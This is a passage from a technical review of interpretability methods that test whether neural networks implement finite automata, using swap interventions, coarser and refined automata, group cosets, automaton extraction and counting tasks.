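If the partial counter's failed swaps end in the three wrong states equally often, each row of its table shows 50% for the right state and about 17% for each wrong one. The zeros in the parity network's table mean it never confuses odd with even, so it would score 100% against a coarser automaton with only those two states.

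The tester can also draw a graph in which each point is a context and two points are linked if swaps succeed in both directions. For the partial counter, the 71% of contexts it handles are all linked to one another, and the rest have no links. For the parity network, swaps in each direction succeed half the time, so about a quarter of the pairs are linked, in no particular pattern. With 1,000 contexts, the largest group in which every pair is linked would have about 710 members for the partial counter and typically eight or nine for the parity network.

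The contrast is weaker if the parity network's guess depends only on the source context, because half the contexts would then always give the right state and would also form a large group. The table of states reached would still have its zeros, so it's worth looking at both the groups and the table.

### Combining several simple models

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis for which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, but a single failure rules out a set. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different inputs to different simple models.

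They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Each simple model has one internal variable, which is one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. At each layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in a 256-dimensional subspace. Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, the models with a partial sum had intermediate scores, and X + Y fitted better than the other two pairs. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but that hypothesis is trivial because it does not specify how the network reaches the answer.

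A *combined causal model* divides the inputs into groups and uses a different simple model for each. For example, a network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. The model's *strength* is the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial models, and its *faithfulness* is its IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while using one informative model for all of them gives full strength but usually lower faithfulness.

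Pîslar and colleagues choose the groups with a greedy algorithm, which always takes the largest group it can find next:

1. For each simple model, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Score the pair 1 if both swaps succeed, ½ if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Sort the inputs by how well they connect with the others.
3. Add inputs to a group in this order, as long as the group's average pair score stays at or above a chosen threshold.
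4. Keep the largest group found for any model, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest.

Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. Each group's score is based only on swaps within that group, so it gives no evidence about swaps between groups.

The experiments used faithfulness thresholds of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%. On the addition task at layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90% and above, but had no advantage at 80%. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10 and 100% faithfulness, single models covered at most half the inputs, while one combination of two models covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every model covered all the inputs.

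The logic results need a baseline because swaps between inputs with the same value of the variable succeed even at a location with no effect on the output, just as swaps between contexts in the same state do. Each variable in these combinations has two equally common values. At a useless location, half the inputs could therefore form a perfect group for one model, and half the remainder could form a perfect group for another. Those two groups would already cover 75% of the inputs, though two such groups can't reach 88%. This problem affects the addition task much less, because at most a tenth of its inputs share any one value of X or of X + Y.

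### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use similar evidence to find where a single hypothesis works and how to improve it. They call two inputs *interchange-consistent* if swaps in both directions give the predicted result for every variable in the hypothesis. A set of inputs is interchange-consistent if every pair in it is. The *interchangeability graph* joins the consistent pairs, as in the counter example, so an interchange-consistent set is a *clique*, meaning that every point in it is joined to every other.

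Finding the largest clique is impractical in large graphs, and a few failed swaps can break up an otherwise good group. Li and colleagues therefore accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Their search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most connections and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected. It then sets aside the largest group found and can search the remaining inputs for more groups.

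Before the search, they discard inputs that the network gets wrong. Afterwards, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier predicts well, the groups are unlikely to be an accident of which inputs were sampled.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each a comparison between two symbols in the input. They looked for a location that stores the final answer and found one with an IIA of about 78%. The graph split the inputs by whether "A and B" is true or false. If "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a location that stores only C appears to store the answer.

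Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and found a location where it fitted almost perfectly. Repeating the analysis at an earlier location where this variable fitted only partly separated out A. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

The method still requires someone to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common, which was easy here because Li and colleagues built the task from A, B and C. The group in which "A and B" is true provides little evidence by itself. The answer there is always "true", so a swap would succeed even if it had no effect.

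Their second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Its prompts describe ten people filling containers, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask who filled one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of pairs were interchange-consistent, but the graph contained a dense group of mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last. The IIA was 90% among new inputs that a rule based on these positions assigned to the group, and 98% when a classifier based on the model's activations assigned them instead. Because the group covers several positions, swaps with no effect would often fail to produce the predicted answer.

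The third experiment is less convincing. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to look for a subspace that stores a city's language separately from facts such as its country and continent. The IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. The dense groups were English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. They conclude that the subspace keeps only coarse clusters of languages. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect on the answer could produce the same groups.

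Sometimes a researcher can't repair a model by changing its rules and has to change its variables instead. Beckers and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ determines X₂ and X₂ determines X₃, and a simple model that combines X₁ and X₃ into a single variable. That variable would have to both affect X₂ and depend on it, which is impossible in a model without loops.

### Partial in states, transitions or inputs

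To apply these methods to an automaton, the tester uses contexts as the points of the graph and joins two contexts only if swaps in both directions succeed with every test suffix. For 500 contexts and the counter's four suffixes, this takes 500 × 499 × 4 = 998,000 runs, which is practical only for fairly small networks.

Testing with a single suffix takes less computation but can be misleading. After any one suffix, the counter rejects from three of its four states. If the swapped location has no effect on the output, swaps between any two contexts in those three states still succeed, and the graph contains a clique with 75% of the contexts. With all four suffixes, the same location gives four separate cliques, one for each state. A large clique is evidence for the counter only if it contains contexts from different states and the tester has used suffixes that distinguish those states.

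An implementation can be partial in three ways, and a different report suits each.

| What is partial | Example on the mod-4 counter | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| States | The network tracks only odd and even | How often swaps from each source state reach each state |
| Transitions | In state 2, the network treats b as if it were a | The success rate for each combination of state and symbol |
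| Inputs | The network runs the counter on 71% of contexts | The share of contexts covered, the IIA among them and a rule that identifies them |

Suffixes containing only a's would not reveal the faulty transition in the table. With b's included, the transition causes failures from more than one source state. After a swap into state 2, the suffix "baa" should lead to acceptance, but the network goes through states 3 and 0 to state 1 and rejects. After a swap into state 1, "abaa" fails for the same reason. A table by source state would suggest that several states are faulty, whereas a table by state and symbol can trace the failures to a single transition.

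Discarding strings that the network gets wrong, as Li and colleagues do, could hide this fault, because the network makes the same mistake without a swap, for example on "aabaa". A tester who uses this filter should therefore report the network's errors without swaps alongside the swap results.

Strength and faithfulness are natural measures for an implementation that works only on some inputs. An automaton usually has infinitely many contexts, so strength is a share of a stated sample of them. If the network runs the counter only on short contexts, its strength is 100% on a sample of short contexts, and adding longer ones lowers it.

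A rule that identifies the covered contexts is more useful than a list because the tester can check it on new contexts. It may also lead to a better automaton. Suppose a network runs the mod-4 counter on strings that begin with a, but tracks only odd and even on strings that begin with b. A single automaton can describe both cases if its states also record the first symbol. This isn't possible for every rule. If the counter worked only on contexts with equal numbers of a's and b's, no finite automaton could recognize those contexts.

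## Which automaton should the network be compared with?

To score a swap, the tester needs an automaton that predicts the result. Knowing the language isn't enough to choose one. A language has only one minimal automaton, but infinitely many larger ones accept the same strings. A network that has learned only part of a task may also fit a smaller automaton better than the minimal one.

### Finer and coarser automata

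A *refined automaton* splits states of the minimal automaton. The mod-8 counter that accepts at 0 and 4 splits each state of the mod-4 counter in two; state 1, for example, becomes states 1 and 5. A *coarser automaton* merges states. Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 leaves an automaton that tracks only whether the number of a's is odd or even. This loses information about the output, because state 0 accepts and state 2 rejects.

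Merging states doesn't always give an automaton. Suppose the tester merges 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The symbol a takes state 0 to state 1, in the same group, but takes state 1 to state 2, in the other group, so the group and the symbol don't determine the next group. A grouping is *closed under transitions* if each symbol takes all the states in a group to the same group.

| Automaton or grouping | States or groups | Does the symbol determine the next one? | Does it determine the output? |
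|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-8 counter | 0 to 7 | yes | yes |
| Mod-4 counter | 0 to 3 | yes | yes |
| Odd or even | {0, 2} and {1, 3} | yes | only for {1, 3} |
| Neighbours merged | {0, 1} and {2, 3} | no | only for {2, 3} |

The counter's four states can be grouped in 15 ways, but only three of these groupings are closed: each state on its own, odd states separated from even states, and all four states together.

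A network that implements an automaton also implements every closed coarser version of it, because one can translate activations into states and then states into groups. Success with a coarser automaton is a weaker result, so the tester usually wants the finest automaton that the swaps support.

Many automata can give the same answers on a set of test strings, even when they have only a few states. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) studied automata with five states: a start state, an accepting state, a rejecting state and two spare ones. The task is to accept strings of A's and B's that contain an A, and strings of 0's and 1's that contain a 0. They found 38,019 automata that give the right answer on all 28 test strings, which have at most three symbols. In some of these automata, accepted strings use only one of the spare states and rejected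 strings only the other, while in others accepted and rejected strings pass through the same spare states. The study did not involve neural networks, but a network's answers on those 28 strings would give no reason to prefer one of these automata to another.

### Detecting a finer automaton

A network with two units, x and y, can run the mod-8 counter. The units start at (1, 0), the symbol a rotates the pair by 45°, and the symbol b leaves it unchanged. The network accepts when x is above 0.9 or below −0.9. The pair is (0.71, 0.71) after one a and (−0.71, −0.71) after five.

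This network passes every mod-4 test in which the tester copies the whole pair. Such a swap reproduces an ordinary run on another string, and the network classifies every string correctly. The network implements the mod-4 counter, but these tests don't detect that it also keeps a finer distinction.

The tester can detect it by comparing activations, rather than outputs, after the swap. If the tester copies the pair from "aaaaa" into the run on "a" and continues with one more a, the pair becomes (0, −1), which is state 6 of the mod-8 counter. Without the swap it would be (0, 1), which is state 2. In the mod-4 counter, both are the same state.

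The other way is to copy only part of the pair between two contexts that lead to the same state of the mod-4 counter. If the tester copies x alone from "aaaaa" into the run on "a", the pair becomes (−0.71, 0.71), which is state 3. The suffix "a" then takes the network to state 4, and it accepts. Under the mod-4 counter it should reject, because both contexts lead to state 1. In the earlier toy network, which makes quarter turns, this swap has no effect, since the pair is the same after five a's as after one.

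In a trained network, a result like this would show only that some difference between the two contexts affects the output. That difference could be the count modulo 8 or the length of the string. To tell which, the tester would have to repeat the swap on contexts that differ in only one of these.

### Merging states to fit a decoder

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, looked for coarser automata in recurrent networks they trained on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. For each network, they trained decoders to predict the minimal automaton's state from the network's state vector. The decoders were generally not very accurate, and their accuracy fell as the number of states grew. Non-linear decoders did no better than linear ones.

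Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating some states alike, so they merged states with a greedy algorithm:

1. Try merging each pair of states.
2. Keep the merger that gives the highest decoding accuracy.
3. Repeat until only two groups remain.

The merged states are called "superstates". Merging makes decoding easier whatever the network does, so the greedy algorithm was compared with merging states at random. The greedy algorithm needed fewer mergers than random merging to reach 90% accuracy.

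They used two scores. *Decoding accuracy* is the share of steps at which the decoder gives the right superstate. For *transitional accuracy*, let f be the decoder for the original states, α the map from states to superstates, and g the network's update function. The score is the share of steps at which

α(f(g(h, σ))) = α(δ(f(h), σ)).

This resembles the one-step condition for implementing an automaton, except that the right-hand side applies the transition rule to the decoded state before merging it. As a result, neither score tests whether the merger is closed. With a perfect decoder for the four states of the quarter-turn network, merging 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 scores 100% on both.

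A linear decoder can even do better on this merger than on the closed one. In the quarter-turn network, x + y is positive in states 0 and 1 and negative in states 2 and 3, so the line x + y = 0 separates the two groups. No straight line separates the even states from the odd ones, because the two even states lie on opposite sides of the origin, as do the two odd states.

Michalenko and colleagues allow mergers that aren't closed by treating the result as a nondeterministic automaton, in which a symbol can lead to several states. Such a machine accepts a string if at least one route ends in an accepting state. Merging the counter's states 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives a machine that accepts every string, because an a can always lead from {0, 1} back to {0, 1}. The odd-or-even machine also results from two mergers, but it accepts only strings with an even number of a's.

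A superstate also doesn't show that the network has lost the distinction between the states it merges. In one of their examples, a valid string has a 3 followed by one or more digits from 4 to 6, and it may also have at least three such digits before the 3. The algorithm merged the two states that allow any number of further digits from 4 to 6. A string that stops in the state before the 3 is invalid, while one that stops in the state after it is valid. A network that classifies both strings correctly must have different state vectors for them, even if a decoder can't separate those vectors reliably.

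Michalenko and colleagues described how easily state vectors sort into groups. They didn't intervene on the networks, so their results don't show whether the networks use those groups to compute later outputs.

### Groups and cosets

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studied tasks whose closed groupings can all be listed mathematically, and tested some of these groupings with swaps. The states in these tasks form a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of rearranging some objects. Each input symbol is a rearrangement x, and the state q is the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far, so the update takes q to qx. The network must name the current state after every symbol. The mod-4 counter has the same form, with a adding 1 and b adding 0.

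A *subgroup* H is a subset that is itself a group. For each state q, the *right coset* Hq is the set of states hq with h in H. The right cosets divide the states into classes of equal size, and each input x takes all the states in one class to states in a single class, because (Hq)x = H(qx).

If every element of the group can occur as a symbol, there are no other closed groupings. Let H be the class that contains the identity e, the operation that changes nothing. If h is in H, then h and e are in the same class, so by closure hk and k are in the same class for any k. If k is also in H, then so is hk. Applying h⁻¹ to h and e shows that h⁻¹ is in H too, so H is a subgroup. A similar argument shows that the class of q is Hq. In the counter, {0, 2} is a subgroup and gives the odd-or-even machine, but {0, 1} is not a subgroup because 1 + 1 = 2 is not in it.

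A subgroup is *normal* if the classes of the two halves of a sequence always determine the class of the whole. Suppose the task is to shuffle three cards. Every shuffle amounts to either an even or an odd number of exchanges of two cards, and adding the results for the two halves gives the result for the whole. The position of card 1 can't be combined this way. Tracking it alone is closed, because the card's position and the next shuffle determine its new position. But suppose one records only where each half takes a card that starts in position 1. If the first half takes card 1 to position 2, the record of the second half doesn't show where card 1 goes next. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and never has to combine two halves, so it can track either kind of class.

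The *abelianization* is the finest division into classes for which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more symbols, a predictor that ignores order can always recover the class but nothing finer.

### Classes in transformers

One task uses the group A₄, which contains the 12 rearrangements of four objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Its abelianization groups the 12 states into three classes of four. Over positions 17 to 100, a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of 100 symbols predicted a state in the right class 99.96% of the time, but the exact state only 24.98% of the time.

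Both figures make sense if the network tracks the class and picks at random among its four members. Its output probabilities fit this explanation: they were almost equal within the correct class, and only 0.05% of the total fell outside it. The pattern also held for other groups, with exact accuracy of about 12.5% for classes of eight states and about 8.3% for classes of 12. In a control task where order never matters, each class has only one state, and a transformer predicted the exact state 99.26% of the time.

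Shuffling the earlier symbols barely changed the predictions. Zhang and Li prove that the best accuracy of a predictor that ignores order approaches 1/f on long sequences, where f is the number of states in a class. They calculate that for the ten groups they examined, the best accuracy at position 17 is within about 0.3 percentage points of this limit.

The A₄ transformer is wrong three times out of four when compared with the 12-state automaton, but it agrees almost perfectly with a coarser automaton whose three states are classes of the original 12. Both the transformer's outputs and probes support the coarser automaton. The probes could decode which class the current state belonged to, but did little better than chance at identifying the state within that class.

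The best automaton for comparison can also depend on the position in the input. Zhang and Li trained a transformer for five million updates on all 24 rearrangements of four objects. It tracked the exact state only for about the first nine symbols. After that, it gave the right class of 12 states 99.67% of the time, but when the class was right, it gave the exact state only 8.28% of the time.

These results extend earlier findings that transformers rely partly on whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Under a different training procedure, five of 21 transformers tracked finer classes that do depend on the order of the inputs.

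### Swapping a class in a recurrent network

For recurrent networks, the most informative task was A₅, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. A₅ has no normal subgroups except itself and the identity alone. Zhang and Li trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, another type of recurrent network. All six went through a stage in which they tracked 20 classes of three states, where each class specifies the positions of two of the five objects. During this stage they named the exact state about a third of the time. All six later learned to name it almost every time, although one LSTM then lost this ability. GRUs trained at a higher learning rate showed no such stage and never learned the task.

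Zhang and Li identified the classes from the networks' errors. If a network outputs p when the true state is q, and both are in the same right coset of H, then pq⁻¹ is in H. On average, about 97% of errors during this stage met this condition. When they checked q⁻¹p instead, only about 10% did, as the theory predicts for right cosets of this subgroup.

They then tested whether the networks used the classes:

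1. Record the state vectors of one layer on 3,072 sequences and average them for each of the 20 classes.
2. Find the few directions along which these averages differ most. There were three such directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two.
3. On new sequences, take a base and a source run in different classes. At position 50, replace the base vector's components along these directions with the source's, and leave everything else alone.
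4. Continue with the base input's remaining 50 symbols. After each one, check whether the network names a state in the class that the source's class should have reached.

Across all six networks, each tested at three points in training, 90.0–99.9% of predictions followed the source's class. Copying the whole layer gave results within 2.5 percentage points of these. As a control, Zhang and Li copied all the other directions and left the selected ones alone, and the predictions then followed the base's class 89.1–99.9% of the time.

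Swapping three directions gives much stronger evidence than swapping the whole recurrent state. Each GRU layer has 510 units, so the swap keeps nearly all of the base vector, and the control shows that what it keeps has little effect on the class. An ineffective swap would score close to zero, because the base and source predictions always differ. The two runs start in different classes, and each symbol permutes the classes, so the runs never reach the same class.

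The method is also less likely to find misleading directions, because it computes them from averages and doesn't optimise them to make swaps succeed. However, Zhang and Li chose their rule for the number of directions after looking at the data. In two of the networks, they also replaced the whole layer's state with random vectors of the same size. Only 4–6.5% of predictions then followed the source's class, about the 5% expected by chance.

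A probe would have been a less reliable way to find these directions. Zhang and Li trained linear probes to decode the class, and the probes were accurate whether or not the units had first been rescaled to the same variance. But after rescaling, the directions the probes used could have little effect on the network's predictions.

In the four networks with three directions, the 20 averages lie almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each symbol acts on them as a rotation. This matches the structure of A₅, which is the same as that of the group of rotations of a dodecahedron, with each class corresponding to one corner. Individual state vectors follow the rotations less closely than the averages do.

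If Zhang and Li had compared these networks only with the full 60-state automaton, they would have found that about a third of the swaps produced the exact state. The networks would have looked like poor implementations of the full automaton, even though they were implementing a 20-state automaton almost perfectly.

The right automaton can also change several times during training. An LSTM trained on all 120 rearrangements of five objects went through classes of 24, 6 and 2 states before it learned to track the exact state. Five ordinary transformers trained on the same task ended up tracking only whether the rearrangement was even or odd. Zhang and Li found no classes from non-normal subgroups in any ordinary transformer. They did find them in one transformer with added feedback from earlier positions, but the result didn't recur with other random seeds. They report the difference between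 the architectures as an observation and don't claim that transformers can't learn such classes.

### Extracting an automaton by queries

Most tasks don't come with a list of subgroups to try. A tester can extract an automaton from the network, as Weiss and colleagues did for recurrent networks, instead of choosing one in advance. The method relies on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*). In a *membership query*, the algorithm asks whether the network accepts a given string. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings and, if it doesn't, requests a counterexample.

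Suppose the network recognises the mod-4 counter's language. L* might proceed as follows:

1. It begins by comparing contexts only by their immediate answers. It proposes an automaton with one accepting and one rejecting state, in which the first a leads to rejection for good.
2. The counterexample "aaaa" shows that this is wrong. The contexts "aa" and "aaa" had looked alike, but after one more a, the network rejects the first and accepts the second. L* therefore adds "a" to its list of test suffixes.
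3. The contexts "a" and "aa" still look alike, but one more a turns them into "aa" and "aaa", which L* can now tell apart. It adds the suffix "aa".
4. The empty string, "a", "aa" and "aaa" now all give different patterns of answers, so L* proposes the mod-4 counter.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a neural network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They divide the space of activations into regions and treat them as the states of a second automaton. They trace both automata in parallel, starting with short strings. If the proposed automaton and the network disagree on a string, that string is a counterexample. They subdivide any region that corresponds to two states of the proposed automaton.

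This approach can reveal that a network has learned a different language from the one intended. Adriaensen and Maene found such a case when they trained transformers only on valid strings. The automaton for one language, strings made entirely of 1's, needs a sink state for strings that contain a 0, but valid strings never reach that state. The networks did not learn it, and they were wrong at every one of the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted automata also lacked the sink state, and they reproduced the networks' predictions perfectly. Comparing these networks only with the intended automaton would have shown that they failed, but not what they had learned instead.

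Similarly, extraction with L* can't find a refined automaton, because L* adds a state only when some suffix separates two contexts. It would extract the mod-4 counter from the network that counts modulo 8.

Extracting the expected automaton doesn't prove that it describes the network in general, either. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on valid and invalid strings for seven small languages and recovered the intended automaton from 19 of 21 networks, including two of the three trained to tell whether the number of 1's is odd. On strings of length 100, those three networks were right only 46% of the time over the last ten positions, and the extracted automata matched their predictions 50% of the time. The search had found the right automaton from short strings, which the networks handled correctly.

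In a recurrent network, the regions found during extraction can suggest an alignment for swap tests, because the network carries its state vector forward. For transformers, Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the output layer, which later positions don't use. Copying those activations would change only the current answer, so a tester would have to look for a stored state elsewhere.

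In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first approximate the transformer with a machine that updates a continuous state symbol by symbol, and then extract a finite automaton from that machine. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states correspond to those of the intermediate machine, not to anything in the transformer.

### When the states don't separate

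Some networks can't implement the minimal automaton for certain languages. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study transformers with fixed numerical precision and no position encoding, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. They prove that these transformers can recognise exactly the regular languages whose minimal automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The mod-4 counter returns to state 0 after every four a's, so no such transformer can recognise its language on inputs of every length.

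Li and Cotterell also trained such transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages, two within this limit and one beyond it. On the first two, every prediction was valid. On the third, the best network gave valid predictions 98.3% of the time, which might suggest that it had nearly learned the automaton.

They then combined the activations from all layers and trained a linear decoder to identify the automaton's state. For the first two languages, the states were cleanly separated. For the third, the states overlapped, and even a non-linear decoder couldn't separate them perfectly. Unlike the superstates that Michalenko and colleagues found, this overlap is consistent with a proof that the network can't fully recognise the language.

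Li and Cotterell's evidence comes from decoders, so it doesn't show what the network computes instead. A coarser automaton that merges the overlapping states might describe the network better, but only if states that are merged together lead to the same merged state on every input symbol.

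## Does a swapped-in state follow the automaton's transitions?

In an automaton, the current state determines the next state as well as the output. If copied activations act as a state, they should change according to the transition function as the network reads more symbols. The tester therefore checks the output after every symbol that follows the swap.

### Checking every later step

Suppose the source input has brought the automaton to state q when the tester copies the activations. The base input then continues with its own suffix w₁…w_m. After the first k symbols of that suffix, the network should accept exactly when

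δ̂(q, w₁…w_k) is in F.

The tester checks this for every k from 0 to m. If the network produces an output only at the end of a string, each k needs a separate run.

The suffix has to come from the base input, and it should differ from the source's suffix. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports such a test on a language model that takes images as well as text. In one problem, the base run holds the value 2 and must next add 3, while the source run holds 12 and ends with the answer 11. If the swap transfers the stored value, the answer should be 12 + 3 = 15. An answer of 11 would mean the swap only copied the source's final answer, and 5 would mean it had no effect. The model never gave the predicted answer in 16 pairs of problems, with swaps at 24 locations for each pair. Each swap replaced the activations of only one token after one block of layers, so the model might still store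 the value elsewhere or across several tokens.

On the mod-4 counter, a swap can give the right output immediately but fail on the next symbol. Suppose we change the original toy network, which accepts when x is greater than ½, so that on each symbol it computes the new (x, y) from the old (u, v) instead of the old (x, y). Without a swap, the two pairs are always equal, so the network's answers stay the same. The tester copies (x, y) from the run on "bbbb", which is in state 0, into the run on "aaab", which is in state 3, and continues with "aaaa".

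| Symbols read since the swap | Predicted state | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | accept | accept |
| a | 1 | reject | accept |
| aa | 2 | reject | reject |
| aaa | 3 | reject | reject |
| aaaa | 0 | accept | reject |

The first output is right because (x, y) controls it. But when the network reads the next symbol, it overwrites (x, y) with a value computed from (u, v), which still holds the base state. The network therefore uses (x, y) to produce its current output and (u, v) to carry the state forward.

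The outputs agree again after the second and third a's, but only because the counter rejects in most of its states. To avoid counting such coincidences, the tester can require every output up to a given step to match, or score only the steps where the source and base states lead to different outputs.

### One step and many steps

A one-step test covers every combination of a state and a symbol, eight in all for the counter. For each one, the tester swaps in the state, lets the network read the symbol, and identifies the state the network has reached. If the network outputs only yes or no, identifying that state requires the separating suffixes from earlier. It's easier if the network outputs its state after each symbol, as in Zhang and Li's tasks.

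If the one-step condition held exactly for every vector the network could reach, including those that swaps create, longer runs would follow the automaton too. A one-step test can't show that the condition holds this widely, because it starts from activations taken directly from an ordinary run. After one more symbol, the network has to continue from activations it computed from a mixture of two runs. A many-step test checks whether these mixed activations still work as a state.

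Suppose the toy network outputs the state whose code is nearest to (x, y). At each symbol, it first replaces (x, y) with 0.8(x, y) + 0.2(u, v), then makes the usual turn. This doesn't change ordinary runs, because (x, y) and (u, v) are equal in them. After a swap of (x, y), the source state's share of (x, y) is 0.8 after one symbol, then 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and the base state makes up the rest. So the network outputs the right state for three symbols and the base run's state from the fourth symbol on. It still passes the one-step test for all eight combinations, whatever the base state.

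The way agreement falls over several steps can help to locate a fault. These figures are for three imaginary networks:

| What goes wrong | After 1 symbol | After 5 symbols | After 20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of swaps fail at once, but all later transitions are right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Each transition has a 2% chance of going wrong | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| The base state takes over, as in the example above | 100% | 0% | 0% |

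A tester who looked only at the fifth symbol couldn't tell the first two rows apart. The second row also needs a comparison with runs that have no swap. If the network gets 2% of transitions wrong in those runs, the decline reflects its ordinary errors and is only weak evidence against the alignment.

The table assumes that a network in the wrong state stays wrong. This is reasonable for the counter, where each symbol takes different states to different states, so only a second error could undo the first. In the automaton that rejects every string containing "aa", the symbol b leads to the start state from both the start state and the state after a single a. Reading b can therefore repair an error. It can also make the source and base predictions identical, which raises agreement even if the swap had no effect. The tester should leave out steps where the two predictions are the same.

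Some networks keep a swapped state for a long time. Zhang and Li followed swapped classes through 50 further symbols in recurrent networks. Liang, Jin and Pan (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026) found that agreement in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, fell from 90.6% one step after the swap to 71.9% nine steps after it.

### A count that recurrent networks carry forward

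Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this kind of test to counting. Their networks read between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols D, then a trigger T, and had to produce an equal number of response symbols R before a stop symbol. In the main version, there are three kinds of D, which all count the same. The networks learned by predicting the next symbol, with the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 held out. Grant and colleagues analysed only networks that solved the task more than 99% of the time.

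They compared the networks with three programs:

- *Up-Down* keeps a single count, which goes up with each D and down with each R, and records whether the trigger has appeared.
- *Up-Up* counts the D's and R's separately and stops when the two counts are equal.
- *Context Distributed* keeps no running count. At every step, it goes back over the whole input, adds 1 for each D, subtracts 1 for each R, and stops when the sum is 0.

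A finite automaton can do this task because the numbers stop at 20. Up-Down corresponds to the minimal automaton, since the rest of the sequence depends only on the phase and the number of responses still due. Up-Up corresponds to a refined one, because it distinguishes three D's and one R from five D's and three R's, even though two responses remain in both cases.

For each swap, Grant and colleagues picked a step in the base sequence and, independently, a step in the source sequence. A swap succeeded only if the network then correctly produced every later symbol that the task determines. For example, suppose the base run has read "DTR" and should stop, while the source run has read "DDD". After the count moves from source to base, the network should produce R three times and then stop.

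This is a good test because the two runs are in different phases. Copying the whole state vector would have put the network back in the demonstration phase, where it would predict more D's or the trigger. Copying only the count should combine the source's count of 3 with the base's response phase, a state that neither run was in. When both runs are in the same phase, copying the count and copying the whole vector lead to the same prediction, so the swap is a weaker test.

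The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the main version. Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the subspaces. A dash marks a combination without a reported score.

| Network | Up-Down: remaining count | Up-Up: number of D's | Context Distributed: value of a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.95 | 0.48 | – |
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.54 | – |
| Transformer without position encoding | 0.11 | – | 0.88 |
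| Transformer with rotary position encoding | 0.13 | – | 0.80 |

In the recurrent networks, the swapped count went up and down as Up-Down predicts, even when it came from the other phase. Looking for single units that track the count would have missed this. In a small 20-unit LSTM, two units tracked the count closely, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.40.

The GRUs' scores fell smoothly as the counts got larger and as the gap between the source and base counts grew. An automaton's states have no sizes or distances, so Grant and colleagues call the variable "graded". They suggest that this may be partly because small counts were more common in the training data. The scoring probably contributes too, because the network has to get 16 outputs right after a swap to a count of 15 in the response phase, but only three after a swap to 2. If each output independently had a 1% chance of being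 wrong, those swaps would succeed 85% and 97% of the time. Measuring agreement at each step would help distinguish a poor transfer of the count from errors that build up later.

In another version of the task, D and R are the same symbol, so that symbol has to raise the count before the trigger and lower it afterwards. LSTMs still scored 0.96 on the remaining count, but GRUs scored only 0.37. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, the GRUs' score rose to 0.99, but Up-Up's two counts then scored 0.97 and 0.98 as well. The remaining count is the number of D's minus the number of R's, so a linear map can convert between the two programs' variables. Grant and colleagues therefore don't conclude that these GRUs have separate variables for the count and the phase.

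### Transformers that count again

The transformers' low scores on the remaining count might only mean that the search missed the right subspace. Grant and colleagues therefore also copied the whole vector at the latest response position, after the first layer. Their transformers with rotary encoding have two layers, so a count computed in the first can reach later positions only through the second layer's attention. Any count the network carries forward must therefore be in the first layer's output. After these swaps, the later outputs still matched the base sequence 96.4% of the time. When they added filler symbols to the task so that position in the sequence no longer revealed the count, the figure was 94.9%.

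This is strong evidence that those networks don't pass a running count from symbol to symbol. The evidence for what they do instead is more mixed. The Context Distributed scores come from swapping embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols. Such a swap is close to changing the symbol itself, so many counting methods would respond to it. A more specific test used a one-layer transformer without position encoding on a simplified task. The transformer's attention averages contributions from all the symbols, and adding or removing one symbol's contribution moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

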